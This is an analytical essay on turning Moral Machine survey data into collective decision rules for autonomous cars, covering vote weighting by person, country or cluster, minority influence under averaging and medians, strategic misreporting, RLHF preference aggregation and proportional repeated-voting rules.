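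They then ran a regression for each trade-off that included all six traits, because the traits overlap (for example, women in the sample were more likely to be young). Every effect was below 0.1. Men were 0.06 less likely than women to spare female characters, and each standard deviation increase in religiosity was associated with a 0.09 increase in sparing humans over pets. The paper gives the first figure as "0.06 percentage point", but the regression predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1, so six percentage points seems more likely.

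On that reading, rebalancing the sample to half men and half women would change the share of choices sparing women by only about one percentage point. Religiosity has a larger effect. Someone one standard deviation more religious than average would be 18 points more likely to spare humans than someone one standard deviation less religious than average, which is close to the 20-point gap between the most extreme countries. Some of those 18 points may reflect differences between countries, because some countries are more religious than others. The dilemmas always came before the survey, so they may also have affected people's answers about religion and politics.

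Small effects show that these six traits predict people's choices poorly. People may still choose differently from one another, because a persistent minority can be spread evenly across every subgroup.

Comparing one trait at a time can also miss a group that leans the other way as a whole. Suppose a population divides into four equal groups, and these shares of their choices favour the young:

| | Secular | Religious |
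|---|---|---|
| **Younger people** | 80% | 80% |
| **Older people** | 80% | 40% |

Older people and religious people, each taken as a whole, favour the young 60% of the time. Younger people and secular people do so 80% of the time. Every comparison by a single trait therefore shows a preference for the young, although older religious people, a quarter of the population, prefer to spare the old. A regression that adds up a separate effect for each trait could also miss this preference, because the best fit to these four numbers predicts that older religious people favour the young 50% of the time, which looks like indifference.

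## Choosing who votes and finding who is outvoted

Whether a group is a minority depends on who votes. The Eastern cluster has most of the people in the clustered countries but only about a quarter of the countries, so it is a majority if each person has one vote and a minority if each country does. Switching from one vote per person to one per country can therefore make it lose, even if no one's moral views change.

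### Four ways to weight the votes

The global AMCEs pool choices, so a visitor who played ten sessions counts ten times as much as someone who played once. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) instead treats each of the 1,303,778 respondents in its version of the data as one voter. This stops frequent visitors from counting extra, but countries with many visitors still have many votes. Awad and colleagues name the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France among the best represented, and the largest national sample is about a fifth of all participants.

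Another option is to give each country one vote. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does this for 137 countries. It fits a preference vector of 24 weights to each country's choices using a Bradley–Terry model, in which an outcome is more likely to be chosen the higher it scores relative to the alternative. The study leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose fitted model predicts less than half of the country's own choices. Disagreement within a country mostly disappears. If 40% of Germans disagree with the rest, they shift Germany's weights somewhat but have no vote of their own.

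Designers could also weight countries by population or give each cluster one vote. The table shows roughly what share of the electorate each cluster would have.

| One vote per | Western | Eastern | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Probably the largest share | Smaller | Smaller |
| Resident | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Country | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Cluster | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The country shares are approximate counts from the supplement's list of nine groups, which covers just over 100 countries. The resident shares use rounded present-day populations for the same countries. Both treat the group containing Russia and Brazil as Western, because most of its members are European, and leave out Kenya, which has a group to itself. The paper reports only the largest and smallest national samples, so the respondent row is inferred from the best-represented countries. All of these except France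 are classed as Western here.

Awad and colleagues consider each of the first three weightings defensible but open to criticism. Counting respondents equally makes sense if the visitors are the people whose views matter, for example because they are likely early buyers. Counting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, so a resident of Luxembourg has about 2,000 times the influence of a resident of India. Weighting by population avoids that, but China and India alone, with about 2.8 billion people, would outweigh the Western and Southern clusters combined.

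Population weighting also magnifies any bias in the samples from large countries. A population-weighted rule would treat the few people in India who visited the Moral Machine site as speaking for all 1.4 billion. Equal weighting also treats the 101 people in the smallest sample as speaking for their whole country.

Another weakness of giving each cluster one vote is that the number of clusters depends on where an analyst cuts the tree. With nine groups instead of three, Kenya would have a ninth of the votes, the same share as the group containing the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Western cluster's share would rise from a third to four ninths.

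### When a whole cluster loses

On the strong preferences the clusters differ in intensity, and a difference in intensity doesn't always lead to a different decision. The Moral Machine's public results page rescales each trade-off across 117 countries so that the weakest national preference scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. Ng and Kasneci list the scores for four countries:

| Country | More lives | Young | Higher status |
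|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Suppose a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. China has a weaker preference than the United States both for the young and for more lives, so we can't tell from these scores whether the two countries would disagree. Each country's choice depends on how it weighs one preference against the other, so halving all of its weights would not change any of its choices.

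The following weights are invented, except for the order of the clusters on age. The score for sparing the child is the weight for youth, and the score for sparing the two elderly people is the weight for one extra life.

| Cluster | Weight for youth | Weight per extra life | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 5 | 4 | The child |
| Eastern | 3 | 4 | The two elderly people |
| Southern | 6 | 4 | The child |

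All three clusters favour sparing the young and saving more lives, but they disagree when a car must spare either a child or two elderly people. The Eastern cluster would spare the elderly people, while the other two would spare the child. If each cluster votes as a bloc, the car spares the elderly people when each resident gets one vote, because the Eastern cluster has 63% of the residents. It spares the child when each country or each cluster gets one vote. Averaging the weights instead of counting votes gives the same result in all three cases.

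Small changes to the dilemma remove the disagreement. With one child against one elderly person, both choices save one life, and every cluster spares the child. With three elderly people instead, the two extra lives score 8, which outweighs youth in every cluster. The Western and Southern clusters never disagree in dilemmas of this kind, because youth is worth 1.25 extra lives in one and 1.5 in the other, and no whole number falls between those values.

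A cluster can therefore look very distinctive on a chart of z-scores and still lose few decisions. It loses when two considerations have nearly equal weight, it favors a different option from the other clusters, and those clusters have more votes. How often that happens depends on both what people think and which dilemmas cars face.

### People who lose on most issues

People in a real cluster don't all vote the same way. Two people from the same country disagree about as often as two people from distant countries, so most people who lose a vote lose it along with some people in their own country and against others. An individual can also lose much more often than the result on any single issue would suggest.

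Suppose five voters decide by majority whether a car may take account of age, social status and lawfulness. They vote on each separately:

| Voter | Age | Status | Lawfulness | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | No | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| **Outcome** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** | |

Each decision has the support of three of the five voters, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of the three issues. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe with this paradox, in which more than half of the voters disagree with the majority outcome on more than half of the issues.

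*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes what happens if someone then calls a vote on the whole package. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer no-yes-no, the exact opposite of yes-no-yes, so it wins three votes to two. Deciding issue by issue still produces the most total agreement, with nine wins out of a possible 15, but six of those go to voters 4 and 5.

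A compromise can put more voters on the winning side of most issues, but here it leaves one voter losing on all of them. If the car may also take account of status, voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 each win two issues and voter 2 wins none. Reversing either of the other decisions instead would still leave four voters with two wins and one with none.

Baharav and colleagues prove that if everyone gives the issues the same relative importance, there is always a compromise package that keeps the majority's decision on more than half of the issues, measured by importance, and has at least as many supporters as opponents. This guarantee fails when voters disagree about importance. Even with only two different sets of weights, every package that avoids majority opposition can be very far from the issue-by-issue result. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who differ mainly in how much they care about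 age and numbers.

Under Wagner's three-fourths rule, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the share of voters on the winning side, averaged across issues, is at least 75%. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to each lose on more than half of the issues, so losing votes must make up more than ½ × ½ = ¼ of all votes cast. In the example above, the winning shares average 60%, so the rule does not exclude the paradox. Baharav and colleagues show that the rule also holds when some issues matter more than others, as long as the average is weighted accordingly.

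To test the global Moral Machine results, we can convert each AMCE into a winning share, (1 + AMCE)/2. An average winning share of 75% requires an average AMCE of 0.5, but the upper ends of the country ranges for the nine trade-offs average about 0.41. Even an imaginary country that matched the strongest national preference on every trade-off would have an average winning share of about 70%. The midpoints of the ranges give about 65%, which is probably closer to the global figure.

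The results therefore fail the test, but this doesn't mean that the paradox occurs. Meeting Wagner's condition is sufficient to rule out the paradox, but not necessary. The rule also applies to shares of voters, while the data are shares of choices. An AMCE doesn't show how many people hold each view, so the true winning shares among voters could be above 75%.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports Laffond and Lainé's result that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, of the issues. With nine trade-offs, no pair may differ on more than three. Among 2.3 million visitors, at least one pair almost certainly does, so this condition is more useful for small committees.

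Both conditions protect a majority of voters from losing on most issues. Protecting smaller groups takes much more agreement. *The Price of Majority Support* describes a generalization that replaces the three-fourths threshold with 1 − α/2, where α is the share of voters who lose on most issues. To guarantee that fewer than 10% of voters lose on most issues, the average winning share must be at least 95%. None of the nine trade-offs in the Moral Machine data comes close to that.

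### Separate rules for countries or clusters

If one rule makes some regions lose, an obvious response is to let each region have its own. Awad and colleagues lean toward this in their supplement, arguing that regulations work only if local people see them as legitimate. Universal rules therefore face an "uphill battle", they argue, and regulators will need to account for differences between societies. They also doubt that the German ethics commission's guidelines would transfer easily to countries more forgiving of jaywalkers.

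Separate national rules would change nothing in dilemmas about a single strong preference. On average, respondents in all 130 countries favour sparing the young, so every national rule would do the same, and people who would rather spare the old would be outvoted in every country. National rules matter mainly when a dilemma combines several trade-offs, or when a country's respondents are close to indifferent on average.

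People within a cluster may also disagree about whether to spare the child or the two elderly people. For example, 55% of people in the Western cluster, 40% in the Eastern and 60% in the Southern might spare the child. These figures are invented, but the clusters' shares of the population are the estimates above. A single rule based on a vote of all residents would then spare the two elderly people, and 46% of residents would be outvoted. With one rule per cluster, cars in the Western and Southern clusters would spare the child, and the share of residents outvoted would fall to 41%.

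That modest improvement is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Under the new rules, 21% of all residents are no longer outvoted. They live in the Western and Southern clusters and would spare the child. Another 16% become outvoted because they live in the same clusters but would spare the two elderly people, which puts them in the worldwide majority but a local minority. In the Eastern cluster nothing changes, and 40% of people are still outvoted.

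Cluster rules would also bind countries that fit their cluster badly. Hungary would follow a rule based largely on responses from Latin America, and Vietnam one based largely on responses from Europe and North America. National rules would avoid this, but for the smallest samples they would rest on the choices of about a hundred website visitors. Countries with fewer than 100 respondents would have no rule unless somebody collected more data.

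Choosing the rule by language wouldn't solve the problem either. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), a study of language models, sorts countries by both official language and cluster, and the two groupings don't match. Arabic is an official language in Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia, but Egypt is in the Eastern cluster, Morocco in the Southern and Tunisia in the Western.

Local preferences may also reflect local inequality, since countries with more unequal incomes show a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status. Awad and colleagues warn that self-driving cars there could protect their wealthy owners at other people's expense. A national rule based on these preferences would give poorer pedestrians the least protection in the countries where inequality is greatest.

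Travel across borders raises a different problem. If the rule depends on where the car is, a car driven from Germany to Spain through France would change rules twice, because Germany and Spain are in the Western cluster and France is in the Southern. A German family on holiday in France would be subject to French preferences without having been consulted. The manufacturer would have to install and maintain every rule, and the car would have to detect which country it was in.

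The rule could instead belong to the car and stay with it when someone sells it or drives it abroad. Drivers would get the rule they bought, but the rule pedestrians faced would depend on which car was approaching. Two cars in Strasbourg, one registered in France and one in Germany, could make opposite choices between the same child and the same elderly couple. This seems harder to defend, since the pedestrians may die and had no part in choosing either rule. Applying the local rule to every car would at least treat people on the same street alike.

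### Auditing a rule by its contested cases

Whichever electorate and rule the designers choose, they can check who loses under it. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, measure a minority's influence by the share of contested cases it wins, and find that averaging preference vectors gives it less than its share of the voters. The same measure works as an audit of any rule:

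1. Choose the electorate and calculate each group's share of the votes.
2. Draw a large set of test dilemmas, as similar as possible to those the cars will face.
3. Work out which outcome each group prefers in each dilemma.
4. Keep the contested cases and run the rule on them.
5. For each group, divide the contested cases it wins by the number in which it disagrees with at least one other group.
6. Put the result beside the group's share of the votes.

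The audit leaves out uncontested cases because they make any rule look good. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* counts a country as approving a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. Suppose a country has strong opinions on 1,000 dilemmas, 400 of them contested. It could lose all 400 and still count as approving the policy, because it agrees with the policy on the other 600. The audit would record that the country won 0% of its contested cases.

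The comparison in the last step is straightforward with only two groups. A group with 40% of the votes that wins 10% of the contested cases has much less influence than its size suggests. With three or more groups, several can agree and win the same case, so the winning percentages add up to more than 100%.

In an invented example, one cluster disagrees with the other two in each of 100 cases. The dissenting cluster is the Eastern in 60 cases, the Southern in 30 and the Western in 10. Each cluster votes as a bloc, and the majority wins.

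| Cluster | Share of residents | Cases won if residents vote | Share of countries | Cases won if countries vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 24% | 30% | 47% | 90% |
| Eastern | 63% | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Southern | 13% | 10% | 28% | 70% |

When residents vote, the Eastern cluster has a majority by itself and wins every case. When countries vote, no cluster has a majority, so any two can outvote the third. The Southern cluster wins 70% of the cases with 28% of the votes, but it wins none of the 30 cases in which it disagrees with both other clusters. An audit should report those cases separately, because they show whether a group has any influence of its own.

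An audit by cluster, age or religion could miss a persistent minority spread across those groups. Auditors should also group people by their estimated preference vectors, wherever they live. Each person's estimate will be rough because it is based on about 17 choices, so some apparent minorities will be due to chance. Fitting the vectors to half of each person's choices and checking the groups against the other half would help exclude those.

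## Averaging everyone's preferences into one decision rule

The first publication to use the Moral Machine data, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, proposed a decision rule for cars. It builds on virtual democracy, in which a computer learns a model of each voter's preferences and decides new cases by the votes those models predict. A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the system averages them beforehand and the car uses only the average.

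### How the system works

The system has four steps:

1. Visitors compare pairs of outcomes. The dataset contains 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.
2. The system learns a preference vector for each voter.
3. It averages the vectors.
4. In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average vector and picks the one with the highest score.

The last step applies only if the car has no technical way out of the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

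The system represents each outcome as a list of 23 features describing those who would die. Twenty count characters of one type, such as girls, female doctors or dogs. The others are the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. No feature records whether the car swerves, so swerving doesn't affect the system's decisions.

A voter's score for an outcome x is β · x, which means multiplying each feature by the voter's weight for it and adding up the results. People don't always choose the outcome they score higher, so the system uses the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which adds a random error to each score. The probability that a voter chooses x over z is then

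P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are equal, the voter picks each outcome half the time. If x scores one point higher, the voter picks it 84% of the time, and with a two-point lead 98% of the time. For each voter, the system looks for the weights that make that person's actual answers most probable.

The average vector is the sum of all the voters' vectors divided by the number of voters. In this model a longer vector means more predictable choices, so a voter who answers consistently affects the average more than one who wavers. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some vector will often fit every answer a voter gave. Doubling that vector's length improves the fit, so unless something limits the length, it depends on where the fitting procedure happens to stop. Some voters may therefore count for more than others for no moral reason.

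### Why average, and how accurate is it?

The system needs a single summary vector for speed, but the choice of the average has a separate justification. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a vector that would reproduce the mix of rankings from all the individual models, with every voter counting equally. They found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they matched scores instead. They proved that, for every possible outcome, the average vector gives the score distribution closest to the average of the voters' own score distributions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions.

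The proof shows that averaging is the right way to achieve that objective, but it gives no reason to prefer the objective to one that leaves minorities with more influence. It also assumes that one person's points can be compared with another's, although the data contain only choices.

Once the system has a single vector, the choice of voting rule largely stops mattering. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, the highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never ranks an outcome lower because it gained support. These include most familiar rules, such as plurality voting and the Borda count, which gives an outcome more points the higher each voter ranks it. A designer who wants to protect minorities by changing the voting rule would have to do so before the averaging step.

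The team tested the average by comparing its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas with those of a Borda count over votes sampled from the individual models. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time when a dilemma had two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time when it had ten.

With two outcomes, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the 98.2% measures how often averaging matches majority rule. In the earlier example, both methods would overrule the 255 people who always spare the old, and this would count as agreement.

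The test also assumes that the individual models are accurate. Nobody knows the voters' true preferences, so the team ran simulations in which it set those preferences itself. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models produced the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The real voters made about half as many comparisons, on 23 features.

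Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, and suggest using a method from later work that assumes all voters' weights come from a common distribution. This improves predictions, but it also pulls the estimate for someone with few answers towards the typical voter, which could make an unusual moral view look more ordinary than it is. They also expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the average, but sincere views that point in opposite directions cancel out in the same way.

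### What an honest minority wins

Feffer and colleagues calculated how much this cancelling disadvantages a minority. They assume two groups, each with a preference vector of length 1 that all its members share. The minority makes up a fraction a of the population, and its vector lies at an angle f to the majority's. The angle ranges from 0 degrees, where the groups agree on everything, to 180 degrees, where they disagree on everything.

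Place the majority's vector along a horizontal axis. The average then has a horizontal part of 1 − a + a cos f and a vertical part of a sin f, so its angle g from the majority's vector satisfies

tan g = a sin f / (1 − a + a cos f).

A group prefers outcome x to outcome z if the difference x − z points within 90 degrees of its vector. Two groups disagree when the difference is within 90 degrees of one vector but not the other. These directions form two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle f between the two vectors. If differences point in every direction equally often, the groups disagree in 2f/360, or f/180, of cases.

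By the same reasoning, the average disagrees with the majority in g/180 of all cases. Since the average lies between the two groups' vectors, it sides with the minority in all of those cases. The minority's share of contested cases is therefore

(g/180) / (f/180) = g/f.

For a minority of 30% at an angle of 90 degrees, tan g = 0.3/0.7, so g is 23.2 degrees and the minority wins 23.2/90 = 25.8% of contested cases. The same calculation for other sizes and angles gives:

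| Angle between the groups | Minority of 10% wins | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 45% wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.7% | 29.6% | 44.9% |
| 90° | 7.0% | 25.8% | 43.7% |
| 150° | 2.3% | 12.5% | 36.4% |

In all of these figures, the minority wins a smaller share of contested cases than its share of the population. At 30 degrees the shortfall is trivial. At 150 degrees, a minority of 30% wins only one contested case in eight, and the groups disagree in 83% of all cases, compared with 17% at 30 degrees.

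The shortfall grows because opposite weights cancel. At 150 degrees, most of the minority's vector points directly against the majority's. That part shortens the average without turning it, which leaves the decisions unchanged. Only the part perpendicular to the majority's vector changes outcomes. For a minority of 30%, the average turns furthest when the groups are about 115 degrees apart. Beyond that angle, further disagreement turns the average back toward the majority's vector.

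### When people misreport their preferences

So far we have assumed that everyone reports their true vector. But someone who knows how the system works might be able to move the average closer to their own view by reporting a different one. Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game between the two groups. Each group can report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector.

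The majority can always get exactly the result it wants by misreporting its preferences. Suppose a minority of 30% honestly reports a vector at 90 degrees to the majority's true vector. This adds a sideways component of 0.3 to the average. If the majority tilts its reported vector 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's, it adds 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3 in the opposite direction. The two cancel, and the average points exactly along the majority's true vector. The majority can do this whatever the minority reports, because the larger group always has enough weight to cancel the smaller one's sideways component.

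The minority can misreport too, but its influence has a limit. It can turn the average away from whatever the majority reports by at most

sin⁻¹(a / (1 − a)),

which is also 25.4 degrees for a minority of 30%. It reaches that limit by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average.

In an equilibrium, neither group can do better by changing only its own report. The average must therefore lie on the majority's true vector, since otherwise the majority would change its report. The minority then wins none of the contested cases. Even if the groups are only 30 degrees apart, its share of these cases falls from 29.6% to zero.

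Returning to honest reporting wouldn't help the minority in that case. If the minority reported its true vector while the majority kept its tilted one, the average would be 9.5 degrees from the majority's true vector, on the side away from the minority. The car would then act against both groups' preferences in about 5% of all dilemmas.

An equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − sin⁻¹(a / (1 − a)), which is about 155° for a minority of 30% and about 125° for a minority of 45%. At larger angles, a majority that tilts away from the minority on one side comes closer to it around the other side, and the minority does better by pulling in that direction. The majority then wants to tilt the other way, so the reports never settle.

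These strategies require the majority to know what the minority will report and how large the minority is, but even a rough estimate helps. Suppose the groups are 90 degrees apart and the majority thinks the minority is 20% of the population when it is really 30%. The majority then tilts its report by 14.5 degrees, which is too little, and the minority wins 11.6% of contested cases, still less than half of what it would win if everyone reported honestly.

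Feffer and colleagues also argue that members of a group wouldn't need to coordinate if they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. The argument is informal, and I would not rely on it for a website with over a million voters, where one person's answers barely change the result, so nobody has much reason to work out a strategy. An organised campaign is a more plausible threat.

Training methods for language models have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a reward model learns from their choices to score outputs, and the system learns to produce outputs that score highly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that learn from several people with different preferences, and shows that people can gain from misreporting their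 preferences under both. It also shows that, under one of them, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result for everyone by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

Preventing this can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if raters can never gain by lying, then in the worst case a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options.

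A direct vote on a dilemma with two outcomes gives people no incentive to lie, because voting for the outcome you like less can only hurt you. That incentive arises when people are asked to set weights that will decide many different cases. But with direct votes, the minority still loses every case where it disagrees with the majority.

### Why medians don't help

A common defence against exaggeration is to replace the average with a median, which extreme reports can't move as far. The coordinate-wise median uses the middle voter's weight for each feature separately.

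Suppose 70 of 100 voters give youth a weight of 3 and lawfulness a weight of 2, while the other 30 give youth 2 and lawfulness 3. Taken separately, the median weights are 3 for youth and 2 for lawfulness. These are the majority's weights, so the majority wins every case where the two groups disagree. The same would happen with 51 voters against 49.

Feffer and colleagues point out that in their two-group setting, the coordinate-wise median removes any reason to lie but may be worse than averaging, since the minority gets nothing even when everybody is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors, doesn't help either. With two uniform groups, it also lands on the majority's vector, and in general it isn't proof against lying. (Using the vector of one randomly drawn voter would give proportional shares and no reason to lie, at the price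 of leaving the decision to chance.)

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a more elaborate median for RLHF, which takes the median of the raters' estimated weights and allows for uncertainty in them. With enough data, raters have little incentive to lie, and average satisfaction approaches the best possible as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. However, the guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature of its behaviour independently. A car choosing between two crashes can't, because saving a child may mean killing somebody who is crossing legally.

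### Which results survive weaker assumptions

The figures for honest averaging depend on dilemmas being spread evenly in all directions, and real dilemmas aren't. In the earlier example of the boy crossing on red and the old man crossing on green, 60 voters put youth first and 40 put lawfulness first. Their vectors are 22.6 degrees apart, so by the formula the minority should win 39.9% of contested cases, almost exactly its share of the voters. But if that dilemma is the only contested one that comes up, the minority loses every time.

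The error can also go the other way. If the lawful side's advantage were always 1.25 times as large as the young side's, the average would favour the lawful side and the minority would win every contested case. The ratio g/f is therefore only a benchmark, and designers would still need to audit the decision rule on realistic dilemmas.

The minority's less-than-proportional influence also depends on each group being uniform. Suppose the minority is 30% of voters and its vector is 90 degrees from the majority's average direction, but the majority is split evenly between vectors 40 degrees to either side of that direction. The majority's two halves partly cancel each other, so the overall average lies 29.2 degrees from the majority's. The minority now wins 32% of the cases in which it disagrees with the majority's average view, slightly more than its share. A divided minority loses influence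 in the same way.

The other results are less fragile in some respects:

- The majority's ability to restore its own vector doesn't depend on which dilemmas come up, but it requires the majority to act together and to know the minority's size and report.
- The result for the coordinate-wise median requires no knowledge or strategy and holds for any mix of dilemmas. It does require more than half of the voters to share the same weights. If three equal groups each care about a different feature and nothing else, the median weight on all three features is zero, and the rule can't choose between any two outcomes.

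*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of groups. The test is whether each group's rate of agreement with the rule, across all pairs of outcomes, is at least its share of the population. This is more lenient than counting only contested cases, because it includes decisions on which everyone agrees. A 30% minority whose preferences are at 90 degrees to the majority's agrees with the average on 63% of all pairs, well above the 30% required. At 150 degrees it agrees on only 27%, so the rule fails the test.

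Averaging can fail this test completely. If two groups have exactly opposite preferences, the average points the same way as the majority's vector, so the minority agrees with none of the resulting decisions. Baharav and colleagues prove this for any mix of dilemmas.

They also show that the problem is how the vectors are averaged, since another single vector, the angular mean, can do better. It minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. With two groups, it minimises (1 − a)g² + a(f − g)², which gives g = af. The minority then wins a fraction g/f = a of contested cases, exactly its share. With more groups, the angular mean still passes the more lenient test for every group if the dilemmas are evenly spread.

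However, a rule can achieve proportional shares by relying on features that neither group cares about. Suppose 70% of people want to spare the young, 30% want to spare the old, and neither group cares about anything else. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's vector, so it must put weight on some other feature, such as lawfulness. If that feature is lawfulness, the minority wins 30% of the cases because of who was crossing legally.

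How much the choice of rule matters depends on how far apart people's preferences are. Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on 137 Moral Machine vectors with 24 weights each. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* covers the same number of countries and uses the same number of weights, so each vector, or "voter", probably represents a country. The average angle between two vectors was only 21 degrees, and the largest was 54. The ordinary average and the angular mean were 0.03 degrees apart, and the choice of rule made almost no difference.

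If the voters are countries, this is reassuring about disagreement between countries but not about disagreement within them.

To see what happens when voters disagree more, the team kept only the two features that drove the vectors furthest apart. Each test ranked ten random outcomes. Dividing the published scores by 137 gives the share of pairs on which the worst-off voter agreed with each rule:

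| Rule | Worst-off voter agrees on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.3% of pairs |
| Geometric median | 0.7% |
| Angular mean | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 3.3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 22% |

A guarantee for single voters gives them little protection when each is a tiny share of the population. One voter in 137 is entitled to get their way in only 0.7% of decisions, so the angular mean passes the test even though it goes against one voter's preference 98.6% of the time.

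Proportional Sequential Borda does much better because it ranks outcomes one at a time and reduces the weight of voters whose preferences have already been met. This advantage would disappear in a crash with only two outcomes. The rule resets voters' weights for each new set of outcomes, so it would follow the majority every time.

### Fitting one model to divided raters

Developers of language models often skip the individual vectors and fit one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons. This differs from averaging people's rewards, because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone preferred it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example where the pooled data make raters look indifferent among all the options, even though one has the highest average reward.

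Suppose 30 of 100 raters strongly prefer answer A and choose it 98% of the time, while the other 70 mildly prefer B and choose A 29.4% of the time. If their comparisons are pooled, A wins 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 29.4% = 50% of them, so a single model scores the two answers equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models use, the first group favours A by 3.9 points and the second favours B by only 0.9. Averaging the individual scores would put A ahead by about 0.55 points. Pooling therefore removes the lead that averaging would give the minority's preferred answer.

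A pooled model can also misrepresent everyone whose preferences it combines. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) discusses work by Dumoulin and colleagues on two raters, one who likes short texts and one who likes long ones. A model fitted to both raters behaves very differently from a model of one person who likes short and long texts but not medium ones. Treating the data as a mixture of separate raters can recover both preferences, but this has worked only in synthetic settings.

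The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. A model trained on the aggregate learns to be direct. Someone in that 40% who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a model that suits them badly in all three ways. The paper cites evidence that models predict minority raters' preferences poorly even when they predict the majority's well.

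More raters can make the problem worse. In an experiment reported in *PrefMoE* (2026), a method with a single shared encoder performed about as well as one with several specialised components when there were ten raters, but far worse when there were 100. The results concern overall performance, so they don't show how much of the loss fell on minorities. They do support Noothigattu and colleagues' suggestion, made for their own system, to summarise voters with a small number of models instead of one.

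Some methods deliberately reduce the influence of unusual answers. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats minority judgements as harmful to training and tries to limit their effect. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate models for cultural minorities, but gives a minority's judgement less weight the more it differs from a global model's prediction. The reasoning is that a small difference is likely to be cultural, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake.

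Treating disagreement as error may be sensible for careless ratings, but it would be a bad assumption for moral dilemmas. People who always spare the old disagree sharply with the global pattern, but their answers are consistent, unlike random mistakes. Averaging already gives a group the least influence relative to its size when it disagrees most, and giving less weight to people who disagree would reduce that influence further.

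Other methods preserve disagreement until a later step. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that single-score methods still risk oversimplifying differences of opinion, and describes alternatives that fit a separate reward model to each group of raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) is closer to the original idea of virtual democracy. It describes each rater with a short list of weights on a few shared patterns of preference. The system can learn these weights from very few comparisons, and it then uses a voting rule to choose an outcome. This addresses the shortage of answers per voter and avoids averaging the vectors, but under majority rule a persistent minority still loses every contested case.

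## Giving groups a proportional share of decisions

Majority voting and averaging settle each dilemma separately, so a persistent minority can lose every contested case. Some rules for repeated voting give more influence to voters who have been losing in earlier votes.

### Voting in rounds

Lackner introduced the standard model in 2020 under the name perpetual voting. The same voters make one decision per round, and the available outcomes can change between rounds. In each round, voters approve the outcomes they find acceptable, and a voting rule picks one outcome. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which they approved the chosen outcome.

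*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) illustrates the problem with friends who have dinner together every week. If they always go to the restaurant with the most votes, a slim majority with the same tastes decides every time. Even a third of the group could get pizza every week if the others all hate pizza but can't agree on an alternative.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) suggests using such rules for virtual democracy. Each voter is then a model of a person or a country, and each round is a dilemma. When a crash has two possible outcomes, the model approves the one it scores higher.

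The model counts all rounds equally, whether a cat or five children are at stake. It also assumes that everybody votes in every round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses artificial delegates to vote for people who miss some rounds. Virtual democracy already does something similar, since each person's model votes in every round.

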